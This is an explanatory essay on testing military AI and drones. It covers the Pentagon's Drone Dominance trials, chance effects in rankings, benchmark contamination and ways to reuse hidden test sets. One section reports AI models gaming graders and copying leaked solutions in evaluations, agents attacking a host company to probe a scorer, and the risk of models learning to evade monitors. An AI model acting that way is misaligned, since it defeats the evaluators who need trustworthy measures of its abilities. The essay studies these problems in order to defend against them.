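In a staged trial, the organisers count misses as well as hits. The Pentagon plans to spend $1.1 billion over two years on cheap attack drones through its Drone Dominance programme, in four rounds called Gauntlets. According to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, the Pentagon wants to cut the price of a drone from $5,000 to about $3,000 and to field more than 200,000 by 2027.

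The programme picked 25 vendors for the first Gauntlet, which began in February 2026. Soldiers flew each system after only two hours of training. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reports that the London company Skycutter came first with 99.3 points out of 100, ahead of Neros with 87.5 and Napatree with 80.3. Skycutter's drone trailed a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres long instead of a radio link, so it had no radio signal to jam.

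The second round was larger and harder. According to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifier in Michigan in June, with 20 drones per company. Those invited to the main event in Colorado in August had about five weeks to deliver 120 armed drones each. Crews had to find and strike a target from 15 kilometres away or in close quarters, and repeated part of each run after dark. In separate lanes, the organisers used jamming and other counter-drone systems against the drones. Judges considered the results, feedback from the operators, and the state of each company's production and supply chain.

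Five companies won places in each of the two mission areas. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Rank determines the size of each order. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Neros came first in the close-quarters area and third in the long-range area, and received an order for 14,000 drones. Perennial Autonomy came first in the long-range area and received an order for 8,000.

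Linking orders to ranks gives small differences a lot of weight. Suppose two drones have true hit rates of 80% and 76%, and each makes 100 attack runs. The worse one will finish ahead about one time in four. Chance matters more in a smaller trial. A drone that hits 16 targets out of 20 could have a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The leaderboard would be more useful if the programme published the number of runs and hits in each task. Travis Metz, who manages the programme, told senators that the first leaderboard was "a snapshot of how the invited vendors performed" on tasks that soldiers had designed, and not a ranking of the best drones in America.

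Deliveries have drawn the clearest criticism, because a near-perfect score is of little use to a unit that has no drones. Tech Times reports that by early June, Neros had shipped all 2,400 drones in its first order, while the other nine companies with contracts had together shipped about 560. Roblin (2026) found in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that parts shortages were still slowing deliveries in August, five months after the first Gauntlet ended.

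Accounts of the total differ too. Officials put the number of drones ordered after the first round at 30,000, but Tech Times counted 20,000 and attributed the gap to Napatree's missing contract. Napatree came third, and an order for 10,000 would be odd when the second-placed company got one for 2,400. The gap may have another cause.

The Gauntlets also provide little evidence about AI in particular. Neros says its winning model can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. The judges scored the whole package, including the pilot, airframe, radio and warhead, so a buyer can't tell how much the software contributed or what updating it would change. ExecutiveGov also lists no task in which a drone had to leave a civilian vehicle alone.

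### Buying for another theatre

Suppose the second command, which already has its detector, now wants an attack drone for the hills and is considering one with a good record in all three places. The Ukrainian footage is most useful for judging target recognition, provided the command's enemy drives similar vehicles. Weighting the results to match the hills' mix of cover and weather helps, as it did with the detector scores.

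The footage can also provide a rough estimate of how much a model's performance drops in a new setting. The platform's staff could train the model on footage from the open steppe in southern Ukraine and test it on footage from the northern forests. If its find rate drops from 85% to 70%, the command should expect a drop at least about as large in the hills, where the enemy and the cameras will differ as well as the landscape. A model that loses only two percentage points between the steppe and the forest is a safer purchase than one that starts higher and loses fifteen.

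Orders in the Brave1 Market are most useful to buyers elsewhere as evidence of the qualities that depend least on the enemy. If Ukrainian crews keep reordering a drone, its batteries probably last, soldiers can probably repair it and the maker probably delivers on time. Resistance to jamming is less certain, because it depends on which frequencies the enemy jams. The orders may also understate the value of features a drone needs in the hills. If Ukrainian units mostly fly over low ground, they have little reason to pay for a motor that copes with thin mountain air.

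One Ukrainian design did well in the American trials. Skycutter developed its winning drone with SkyFall, the Ukrainian company that makes the Vampire. This is mildly encouraging, but the first Gauntlet included heavy jamming, as the front in Ukraine does, so the two settings were more alike than their locations might suggest. Battlefield results may carry over less well to different terrain, such as wooded hills, where a drone's cable could snag on the trees.

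The Gauntlet tasks may be more useful to the second command than the Gauntlet scores. The command can run the same tasks in its own hills, with its own soldiers, nets and jammers, and add civilian trucks that the drone must not attack. Buying 20 drones from each of the three leading companies at $5,000 apiece would cost $300,000, compared with $70 million for an order of 14,000 at the same price. Twenty drones per company are too few to separate close rivals, but enough to show a large drop in performance, such as from 16 hits out of 20 in the American trial to 6 out of 20 in the snow.

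## What happens when systems are tuned to pass the tests?

A supplier that ranks high in a Gauntlet can win an order for thousands of drones, and a poor score in Britain's AI Model Arena can end a bid, so suppliers have good reason to tune their systems to score well. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it, applies to these scores as it does to Ukraine's points scheme.

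A test score can mislead a buyer in four ways. The buyer may pick a product that scored highest among many entries by luck. The supplier may train its product on the test or on close copies of it. The supplier may also improve only what the test measures. Finally, the product may satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task. Some of these can happen even when the supplier is honest. Luck can mislead buyers even if no supplier tunes its product to the test, and an AI agent can exploit a scoring rule against its developer's wishes.

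### The luckiest of twenty entries

Suppose 20 suppliers enter detectors that are all equally good, each labelling 80% of vehicles correctly. The test contains 400 pictures. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one detector's score, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

When 20 scores vary by chance alone, the highest lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The expected score of the winner is therefore

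80% + 1.87 × 2 points = about 83.7%.

The winner is no better than the other 19, and on 400 new pictures it would score 80% on average. With 100 equally good entries, the number the AI Model Arena can assess at once, the expected winning score rises to about 85%. A longer test reduces the effect. With 1,600 pictures, the standard error halves and the best of 20 would score about 81.9%. The same arithmetic applies to a single supplier that tries 20 settings on the test and submits the best one.

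The calculation assumes that the detectors fail on different pictures. In practice, most of them probably fail on the same hard pictures, so their scores are closer together. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the expected winning score is 82.6%.

Luck can also hide a better product. Suppose one of the 20 detectors has a true accuracy of 82% and the other 19 are at 80%. The better one will get the top score on the 400-picture test less than a quarter of the time, so a buyer who pays extra for the top scorer will usually get a detector that is no more accurate than the rest.

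### Training on the test

Suppose a detector finds 85% of the vehicles in pictures it has never seen. Its supplier has trained it on 300 of the 1,000 pictures in the test, and on those it now finds 99%. Its score is

0.70 × 85% + 0.30 × 99% = 89.2%.

This can happen without the supplier intending it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, and that text can include published tests.

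The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a test suite of 500 programming problems. Each problem gives the model a description of a real fault in a public software project, along with the code from before the fault was repaired. The model has to write its own repair, which is then tested with hidden checks. OpenAI published the suite in August 2024 after three experts reviewed each candidate problem, and developers of leading models regularly reported their scores on it.

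In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the hidden tests required the repair to be written in a particular way that the problem description didn't mention, so they rejected repairs that worked.

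That percentage is about 82 of the 500 problems. If nobody could pass any of those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 83.6%, and a score well above that would suggest knowledge of the answers more than skill. The best models had reached 80.9%. The assumption that nobody could pass those problems is extreme, since a model may guess what a faulty check requires.

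OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the answers. It had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the wording. OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but did not estimate how many points this adds to a score. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people rank coding models, but its finding is more credible because it also implicates its own model.

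OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The data company Scale AI had built the benchmark from longer and more realistic tasks and had tried to keep out code that models already knew. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the suite), and a separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

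A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 passes must have been on tasks they considered broken. Loose checks could explain up to about 69 of these, because the engineers found that for 9.4% of the suite, the main fault was a check that an incomplete repair could pass. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other main faults, such as unstated requirements. A model could have guessed those requirements or could have known the answer, and the audit does not establish which.

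Copying appears to have played some part. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied existing solutions instead of working out their own.

A secret military test suite is less likely to end up in training data by accident. But faults in SWE-bench Verified remained for a year and a half, even though thousands of programmers could inspect it. A bad answer key could last much longer in a classified suite that only a few people may open.

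### Meeting the specification and failing the mission

A supplier can improve a product on everything the test measures, without cheating, and still make it worse for the buyer. Suppose a new version of the detector finds 99% of vehicles in the open but only 70% of those under cover, compared with 96% and 81% for version 3. Its score on the farmland test rises slightly, from 93% to 93.2%, but its expected find rate in the hills falls from 85.5% to 78.7%.

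The Pentagon's operational test office described a similar gap in the requirements for the P-8A, a US Navy patrol aircraft whose main job is to find and sink submarines. The office's *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2014) states that the aircraft could meet all its key requirements and still have significant shortfalls in its missions. Those requirements covered matters such as reliability, radios, self-protection, and how far the aircraft could carry its weapons and sonobuoys (floating listening devices), but none directly covered finding and sinking a submarine. The office's director wrote that, in an extreme case, the contractor could meet them all with an aircraft that had "no mission capability whatsoever".

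That extreme case was hypothetical, but part of the gap was real. The programme's own report, *P-8A December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013), described the aircraft as "on track to meet all Key Performance Parameters". After operational trials between September 2012 and March 2013, the test office found the aircraft not effective for searching wide areas for submarines, according to Australian Aviation. The Navy had already planned better sensors. DOT&E later reported that a new search sensor worked well in some test conditions but did not deliver the full capability the Navy required.

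Nothing in these reports suggests that the manufacturer, Boeing, set out to exploit the requirements. The Navy's requirements were useful but incomplete, and managers reviewed progress against them. DOT&E warned that the Pentagon could therefore be making early purchasing decisions using standards that left out the main reason for buying the aircraft. DOT&E wanted operational tests to measure whether crews accomplished the mission accurately and in time. For the second command, that means measuring whether the detector drew a box round the vehicle in the valley and also whether the command hears about the vehicle within ten minutes.

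In an older American case, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft vehicle did well against its specifications and then failed in the field. It had two radar-directed 40 mm guns and was meant to protect troops near the front from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army set 12 firm requirements and let the competing contractors trade off 43 others to reduce costs. The winner, Ford Aerospace, left out night vision. Its warranty required it to fix any failure to meet the specifications in controlled tests, but did not cover the gun's performance in realistic battlefield trials.

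In controlled tests, which ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 86.5%. Realistic trials ended a month later. The Army concluded that the gun was significantly better than the weapon it was meant to replace, but the test office found it only marginally better than other available air defence weapons, ineffective in its mission and too often out of order for combat. The secretary of defence accepted the test office's view and cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 of a planned 614 guns. The programme had cost $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985). Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* reports that the gun had trouble hitting a hovering helicopter in field tests.

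The Sergeant York is a less pure example of Goodhart's law than the P-8A, because some of the specifications covered what went wrong. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including those in target detection and survival against some countermeasures. The total of "141 out of 163" did not show how significant these failures were.

Buyers and legislators also received incomplete results. In one durability test, the Army planned to fire 15,000 rounds from the gun and drive it 4,000 miles. Henry Connor, a GAO official, told a Senate committee that it fired about 3,600 rounds and travelled less than 300 miles, partly because its subsystems kept failing (Connor, 1984). In its summary to Congress, the Pentagon said only that testers had carried out fewer events than planned.

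### When the system exploits the scoring

Unlike an older detector, an AI agent with tools can look for weaknesses in the way people score it, and it sometimes finds them. Suppose the second command scores its planning assistant by how much of a valley the assistant marks as searched. The assistant could reach 100% by marking areas that no drone has flown over.

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reviewed the centre's test records for cheating by models. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test is meant to measure and how the testers built it, and they make no assumption about what the model intends. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model obtains information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the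 task.

An AI tool searched the records, which the centre had collected for other purposes, for suspicious runs, and people checked every case the centre counted as successful cheating. On Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles, models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the figure was also about 0.3%, with both kinds of cheating combined. On the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software weaknesses, it was at least 4.8%. These figures are lower bounds because the search tool could have missed cases.

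The records cover different models and different numbers of attempts, so they can't show which model cheats most. The 4.8% comes from a suite of 15 tasks, and several models exploited the same few, which suggests that fixing those tasks would prevent much of the cheating. CAISI also found that models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore depend on how well the testers have closed loopholes in the tasks, and it could rise as models become more capable.

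A few percentage points of undeserved credit can change which assistant ranks first. If assistant A properly solves 30% of the tasks, and assistant B properly solves 27% but is wrongly credited with another 4.8%, B ranks first with 31.8%.

The effect can be far larger on difficult tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. METR (2026) gives three results, depending on how it scores the runs where the model cheated.

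| How METR scores the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of the estimates a robust measurement. Part of the instability comes from the test suite, since only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory might get a different result. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text before publication,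 though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

A buyer who wants to know how much work the model will do as instructed should count the cheating runs as failures. An intelligence officer assessing what an enemy could do with the same model should treat 11.3 hours as a conservative estimate, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Neither of them can get their answer from a figure that counts the cheating runs as successes.

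A model's ability to find gaps in a test can also affect people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked rather than at stealing the answers.

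The rate of detected cheating can become misleading. If developers train models until monitors stop reporting cheating, the models may have become honest or may have learned to avoid detection. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and wrote that it could become more worried if later models appeared much better behaved. A military buyer should ask how the supplier achieved a low cheating rate, and whether independent testers looked for cheating that the supplier's own monitors would have missed.

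### How to tell tuning from real improvement

Tuning a product to a test can improve the product. If the second command's suite contains the right trucks, nets and snow, a supplier who works hard on the score will probably build a better detector for the hills. Engineers need a measurable target, and a good suite gives them one. GAO similarly thought, when it reviewed the Sergeant York's warranty, that the benefits of meeting specifications in controlled tests would probably carry over to the battlefield to some extent.

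Coding benchmarks also offer some evidence that an inflated score can still be good enough for a shortlist. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that the four models that had led on SWE-bench Verified led again on its harder test, though with considerably lower scores. The evidence is limited because four models are a small sample, both tests use the same kind of task, and about 30% of the newer test later turned out to be broken.

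To tell the two apart, a buyer can change one part of the test at a time and see whether the gain survives.

| Reason for the higher score | New cases, same scoring | Experts check the work themselves | Trial of the whole mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Drops by a few points | No change | Little or no gain |
| Training on the test | Drops, sometimes by a lot | Usually no change | Little or no gain |
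| Better only at what the test measures | No change | No change | Little or no gain |
| Exploiting the scoring | May not change | Drops | Little or no gain |
| Real improvement | No change | No change | Clear gain |

Testing a product on new cases helps to distinguish skill from memorised answers, and the size of any drop in its score helps to distinguish memorisation from luck. In the example with 20 equal detectors, the winner should lose about 3.7 points on a second set of 400 pictures. A drop of 10 points would be hard to explain by chance. But new cases alone don't expose a product that is good only at what the suite measures, or one that exploits an unchanged scoring rule.

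Suppose the supplier reports that version 5 of the detector scores 93% on the second command's suite, compared with 85% for version 4. The command photographs another 1,000 vehicles in the hills and runs both versions on the new images. If version 4 finds 850 and version 5 finds 915, the improvement is about four fifths of what the supplier reported, and the command can reasonably spend money on a flight trial with its analysts. If version 5 finds only 860, the difference could be chance, and the command should ask the supplier what data it used to train version 5 before paying for any flights.

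## How can a test suite be reused without losing its value?

Photographing another 1,000 vehicles whenever a score looks doubtful is expensive, so the second command will want to use one suite many times. In this example, its suite now contains 2,000 pictures from the hills. Each score the command reports gives a supplier a little information about those pictures, which the supplier can use to raise the next score without improving the detector.

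### What each score gives away

If a supplier finishes its detector before the test, only chance separates the score from the rate the detector would achieve on all similar pictures. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how likely a large chance error is. The union bound extends the limit to several detectors by adding up their separate chances of error. For k detectors and n independent pictures, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

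2k × e^(−2nε²).

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

With 2,000 pictures, the worst-case 95% bound is 3.0 percentage points for one detector and 4.6 points for 100. The usual margin of error for a single detector that finds 85% of vehicles is smaller, about 1.6 points. Testing 100 detectors instead of one adds only about a point and a half to the bound, so reuse seems to lose little precision.

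But the calculation holds only if the suppliers fixed all 100 detectors before anyone saw a score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works once a supplier gets feedback. Suppose each picture needs one of two answers, military or civilian, and a supplier submits 100 sets of random answers. By luck, each set scores slightly above or below 50%. The supplier reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which raises the average score of the 100 sets to about 50.9%. It then answers each picture by majority vote of the 100 sets. The vote scores about 57% on the suite, although it would score 50% on new pictures. This seven-point error is well outside the 4.6-point bound. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulated a version of the attack on 1,000 items and reached about 80% within 1,000 entries.

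Hiding the pictures doesn't prevent this, because software can calculate a random-looking but repeatable answer from each picture it receives. Honest engineers can do something similar by accident. If they keep each change that raises the score and drop each one that lowers it, some of the changes they keep will have helped only by luck.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report fewer scores. The tester chooses a margin, for example five points, and follows the same steps for each entry:

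1. Calculate the entry's score on the hidden answers.
2. If it beats the supplier's best published score by more than the margin, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

A supplier whose first entry scores 81% sees a published score of 80%. Its second entry scores 84%, which is not above 85%, so it still sees 80% and can't tell whether the second entry was better or worse than the first. A third entry at 86% raises the published score to 85%.

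The method works because it limits how many different feedback histories a supplier could receive. With a five-point margin, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many entries the supplier makes. Blum and Hardt count all the possible histories, treat every detector that could result from them as if the supplier had fixed it in advance, and apply the union bound to all of them.

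That collection is still large, so the guarantee is weak for a suite of ordinary size. With 2,000 pictures and 100 entries from one supplier, the theorem gives a 95% bound of about 26 points, even with the best margin. A five-point bound would require about 283,000 pictures, compared with about 1,700 for 100 entries fixed in advance. The best margin for 2,000 pictures is about eight points. Detectors at 85% and 91% would then get the same published score of 88%, so a buyer choosing between close rivals would learn very little.

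The Ladder did much better in trials than the theorem guarantees. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, Blum and Hardt found that ordinary reporting gave badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also used the Ladder to rescore a real machine-learning contest hosted on the website Kaggle, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid entries, and the rankings barely changed. Kaggle's ordinary scores also showed little inflation in that contest, so the Ladder probably matters most against a persistent or dishonest supplier.

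Both trials used a version that sets the margin automatically with a significance test. Zheng later found a way to inflate scores under that version, so a buyer should choose a fixed margin. He also showed that publishing only the ranking is unsafe, because a supplier with two accounts can change one answer at a time and tell from the accounts' order whether each change was correct.

A defence buyer can meet some of the Ladder's assumptions. It can keep the answers hidden and limit each company to one account by contract, although two bidders might use the same subcontractor's detector. Zheng found that the possible error grows with the number of accounts one participant controls. It is much harder to ensure that the pictures are independent draws from the conditions of future use, which the Ladder also assumes. If pictures from the same flight resemble each other as much as in the earlier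 farmland example, the 2,000 pictures provide only as much information as about 417 independent ones, and even the bound for a single entry grows from 3.0 to roughly 6.7 points. The bounds also don't cover any kind of net that appears after the command took the pictures.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses two sets of data, one that the supplier can see and one that the tester keeps hidden. The visible set in the paper is the training data, but the proof allows any additional set, so a buyer could issue a practice set instead. The paper's algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the detector's scores on the two sets.

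If the practice and hidden scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the tester reports the practice score, which the supplier already knows. If they differ by more, the tester reports the hidden score with a small random error added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The threshold also varies slightly at random, so a supplier can't locate it exactly. When the budget runs out, the tester stops reporting scores.

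For example, version 5 of the detector scores 88% on the practice set and 86% on the hidden set. The tester reports 88%, so the supplier learns only that the hidden score is within about four points of that. The supplier then tunes version 6 to the practice pictures until the detector scores 95% on them, but the hidden score is still 86%. This time the tester reports something like 86.7%, and the budget drops from ten to nine. A supplier that keeps overfitting to the practice set soon stops getting feedback.

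Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data in which the answers were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They selected the variables that seemed to predict the answers in both the training set and the hidden set, then built a classifier from them. When they reused a hidden set of 10,000 items in the ordinary way, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was a valid estimate to within the threshold. In a second experiment, where the data contained some real patterns, they still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

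The proof again requires far more data than a command could collect: about 55 million hidden items for a five-point error, 100 questions and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues write that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment. The proof also assumes that items are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and battlefield pictures don't meet that assumption.

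A defence buyer can control access by running the software on its own computer and letting nobody query the hidden set directly. The random error is a bigger problem, because a company that loses a contract by half a point will object if the tester added half a point of noise. The method therefore suits feedback during development better than the final ranking of bids.

### Few entries and rounded scores

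Limiting entries gives a guarantee that a command can afford. If the command reports a supplier's first score only to the nearest five points, the supplier can hear one of 21 answers, from 0% to 100%. It can therefore respond with at most 21 different second entries. Ten suppliers with two entries each can produce no more than

10 × (1 + 21) = 220

possible entries, and the first formula with k = 220 gives a bound of 4.8 points. Dwork and colleagues prove the general principle that short answers leave less room for overfitting.

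The number of entries matters more than the rounding. The bound is 5.8 points with two entries and exact scores, but 9.1 with ten entries and rounded scores. The count also assumes that suppliers do not share their scores. If all ten shared their rounded scores before the second entry, the bound would rise from 4.8 to about 9.5 points.

Under a strict limit on entries, a good supplier can waste one on a trivial fault, such as software that reads the colour channels in the wrong order. The command can avoid this by offering an uncounted trial run on practice pictures. Limiting entries does not address leaked pictures or the chance that a supplier wins by luck.

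### Sealed questions and NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

A sealed test keeps both the questions and the answers hidden, so suppliers have to hand over their software and the buyer has to run it on its own secure machines. In a speaker-recognition test run by NIST, for instance, participants sign an agreement and submit their algorithms in containers, which are packages that include everything the software needs to run.

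If a supplier offers its model only over the internet, testers have to send their questions to the supplier's computers. Scale AI and CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI) have built a benchmark of 600 held-out chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and Scale has already run about 30 models on it. If any of those models ran on their developers' own servers, those developers have already received the questions. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has been working with OpenMined, a non-profit, since March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential.

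NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July as a public attempt at large-scale sealed testing (NIST, 2026). The voluntary programme grades models on data it withholds. Organisations can supply either an unpublished dataset with a task or a model. The data owner learns how leading models perform on its problem, and the model's developer can compare its results with those of others. NIST wants the programme to grow to hundreds of tests and become fully automatic.

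The road map has four phases. In the first, NIST adds very few outside tests and models while it works out its procedures. In the second, it adds more kinds of tasks and scoring methods. In the third, it expands to many tests and models, and in the fourth it keeps expanding and adapts to new needs. The phases have no dates because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations join.

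AITE started with three image tests. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, they contain 641 items on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on checking genetic variants and 3,000 on spotting public safety events in video frames. Evaluations were due to begin in August. In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only NIST's own example, an open model from autumn 2025:

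| Test | Measure (lower is better) | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Mean squared error | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| Genetic variants | Average error rate | 0.561 | 0.549 to 0.572 |
| Public safety events | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 | 0.031 to 0.104 |

If the genetic measure is a plain average of the two error rates, as its name suggests, random guessing would score 0.5, and the example model did worse than that. On the public safety test, the interval's upper bound is more than three times its lower bound despite 3,000 items, perhaps because few of them show an event. One example model shows that the testing system runs, but not whether sealing the data keeps scores reliable over years of use.

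Sealing prevents a supplier from training on the test, but it doesn't stop the supplier from learning from its scores. NIST posts the results publicly, and the road map sets no limit on repeat entries, although the participation rules may. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that performance on the tests may not carry over to new data. None of the three tests is military, but NIST aims to make the system secure enough for sensitive, unclassified operational data. A command could then submit its pictures from the hills as a data provider, if they were unclassified.

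### Changing the pictures and checking the work

Rotating part of a suite limits how long a leaked picture is useful. However, the command has to produce new pictures, and these may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes scores harder to compare from year to year. Keeping half the old pictures in each edition gives the command a shared set on which to compare scores. It could also use item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 includes an appendix on this method. Rotation fails if the new pictures resemble the old ones too closely. If the command photographs the same ten trucks every year, a supplier can train its model to recognise those trucks.

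Combat footage recorded after the supplier delivered its software is safer in this respect, although its labels are often uncertain and it can't include tricks the enemy adopts later. People can also compete to produce new cases. In NIST's GenAI programme, some participants generate synthetic content and others try to detect it. The command could similarly ask one of its own units to invent camouflage that fools the leading detector. The unit would need time and materials, and its tricks might still differ from the enemy's.

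The command should read the planning assistant's transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the system did, as well as its scores. Reading 100 transcripts at 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours. If the assistant exploits the scoring in 2% of runs, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one such run. The reader still has to recognise the exploit, and a transcript may omit what happened inside a tool the assistant used. A detector produces only boxes, so there is little to read, but an analyst can check its errors for patterns.

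A surprise field check can catch a supplier that sends its best engineers and a specially adjusted detector to the official trial. The command could hide 20 of its own vehicles along the route of a routine unarmed flight without telling the supplier. This takes about a day's work but is less sensitive than the monthly check with 50 vehicles. If the command investigates whenever the detector finds 13 or fewer of the 20, it will catch a drop in the detection rate from 85% to 60% three times out of four, but a drop to 75% only about one time in five.

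Surprise tests also make cooperation harder. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, argues in its checklist for field tests of police AI that researchers, police departments and vendors have to work together to create the conditions for a good test. A military buyer could agree on the method and safety rules with the supplier in the contract, and keep only the date and place secret.

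For the final decision, the command can use a second private suite that no supplier has received any score from. This exposes a detector tuned to the first suite, but the command must build and guard both. If the same people made both suites in the same valley, both will lack the same things, such as thermal decoys. Each time the command announces a winner, it also reveals something about the private suite.

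### What a losing supplier can learn

A supplier that loses a contract can reasonably ask why, but a full explanation would reveal the test questions. Without seeing a question, though, the supplier can't point out a mistake in its answer key, and OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed that such mistakes can be common.

The buyer can resolve much of the conflict by keeping the questions secret and publishing the rules. For AITE's public safety test, NIST (2026) publishes a specification of the task, the input and output formats, and the scoring method, but keeps the video frames hidden. A supplier to the second command should likewise know before it enters what counts as a find, how heavily the command penalises a mislabelled civilian vehicle, and the pass mark.

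The US government has been more secretive about another set of tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The administration later declined to release key documents about what appears to be the same framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A non-profit had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The dispute is about public access rather than suppliers' rights, but outsiders can't judge whether the tests are fair without seeing the rules.

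Results are harder to share than rules. Knowing its score in each of twelve combinations of cover and weather would help a supplier. But if the command reports all twelve scores to the nearest five points after the first entry, the number of possible answers rises from 21 to 21^12, and the bound for ten suppliers with two entries each grows from 4.8 to 10.3 points.

The best time for detailed feedback is therefore after the last entry, on pictures the command is about to retire. Suppliers can then see those pictures, the official answers and their own mistakes. An independent reviewer with security clearance could check disputed answers on pictures that must stay sealed. The supplier would have to trust the reviewer, which is a drawback for a company that believes the test was wrong.

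### One suite in three purchases

Suppose the second command buys detectors once a year for three years. It divides its pictures into blocks of 1,000, with no two blocks sharing a flight or, where possible, a valley. The original suite of 2,000 pictures becomes blocks A and B. The command adds block C before the first purchase, D before the second and E before the third.

| | First purchase | Second purchase | Third purchase |
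|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of all bids | A and B | B and C | C and D |
| Final decision, on unused pictures | C | D | E |
| Released to suppliers afterwards | A | B | C |

This takes 5,000 pictures in total, compared with 9,000 if the command built everything afresh each year.

Each year the command publishes the rules and lets ten suppliers enter the screening twice, with the first score rounded to the nearest five points. It takes copies of the three best detectors before opening the unused block, then runs each detector on that block once. For three detectors and 1,000 pictures, the bound is 4.9 points, so a lead of one or two points should not settle the purchase, and a flight trial with analysts should count for more. The command then releases the oldest block with all its answers, and within six months it checks the winner without warning.

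The screening scores become less reliable with each purchase because suppliers return with what they learned the year before. If each supplier learns only its own two rounded scores, whether it reached the final and who won, the screening bound rises from 4.8 points in the first purchase to 6.7 in the second and 7.2 in the third. These figures assume that the pictures are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Under these rules, a losing finalist in the first purchase cannot see the pictures that decided that purchase until after the third, unless a reviewer checks them sooner.

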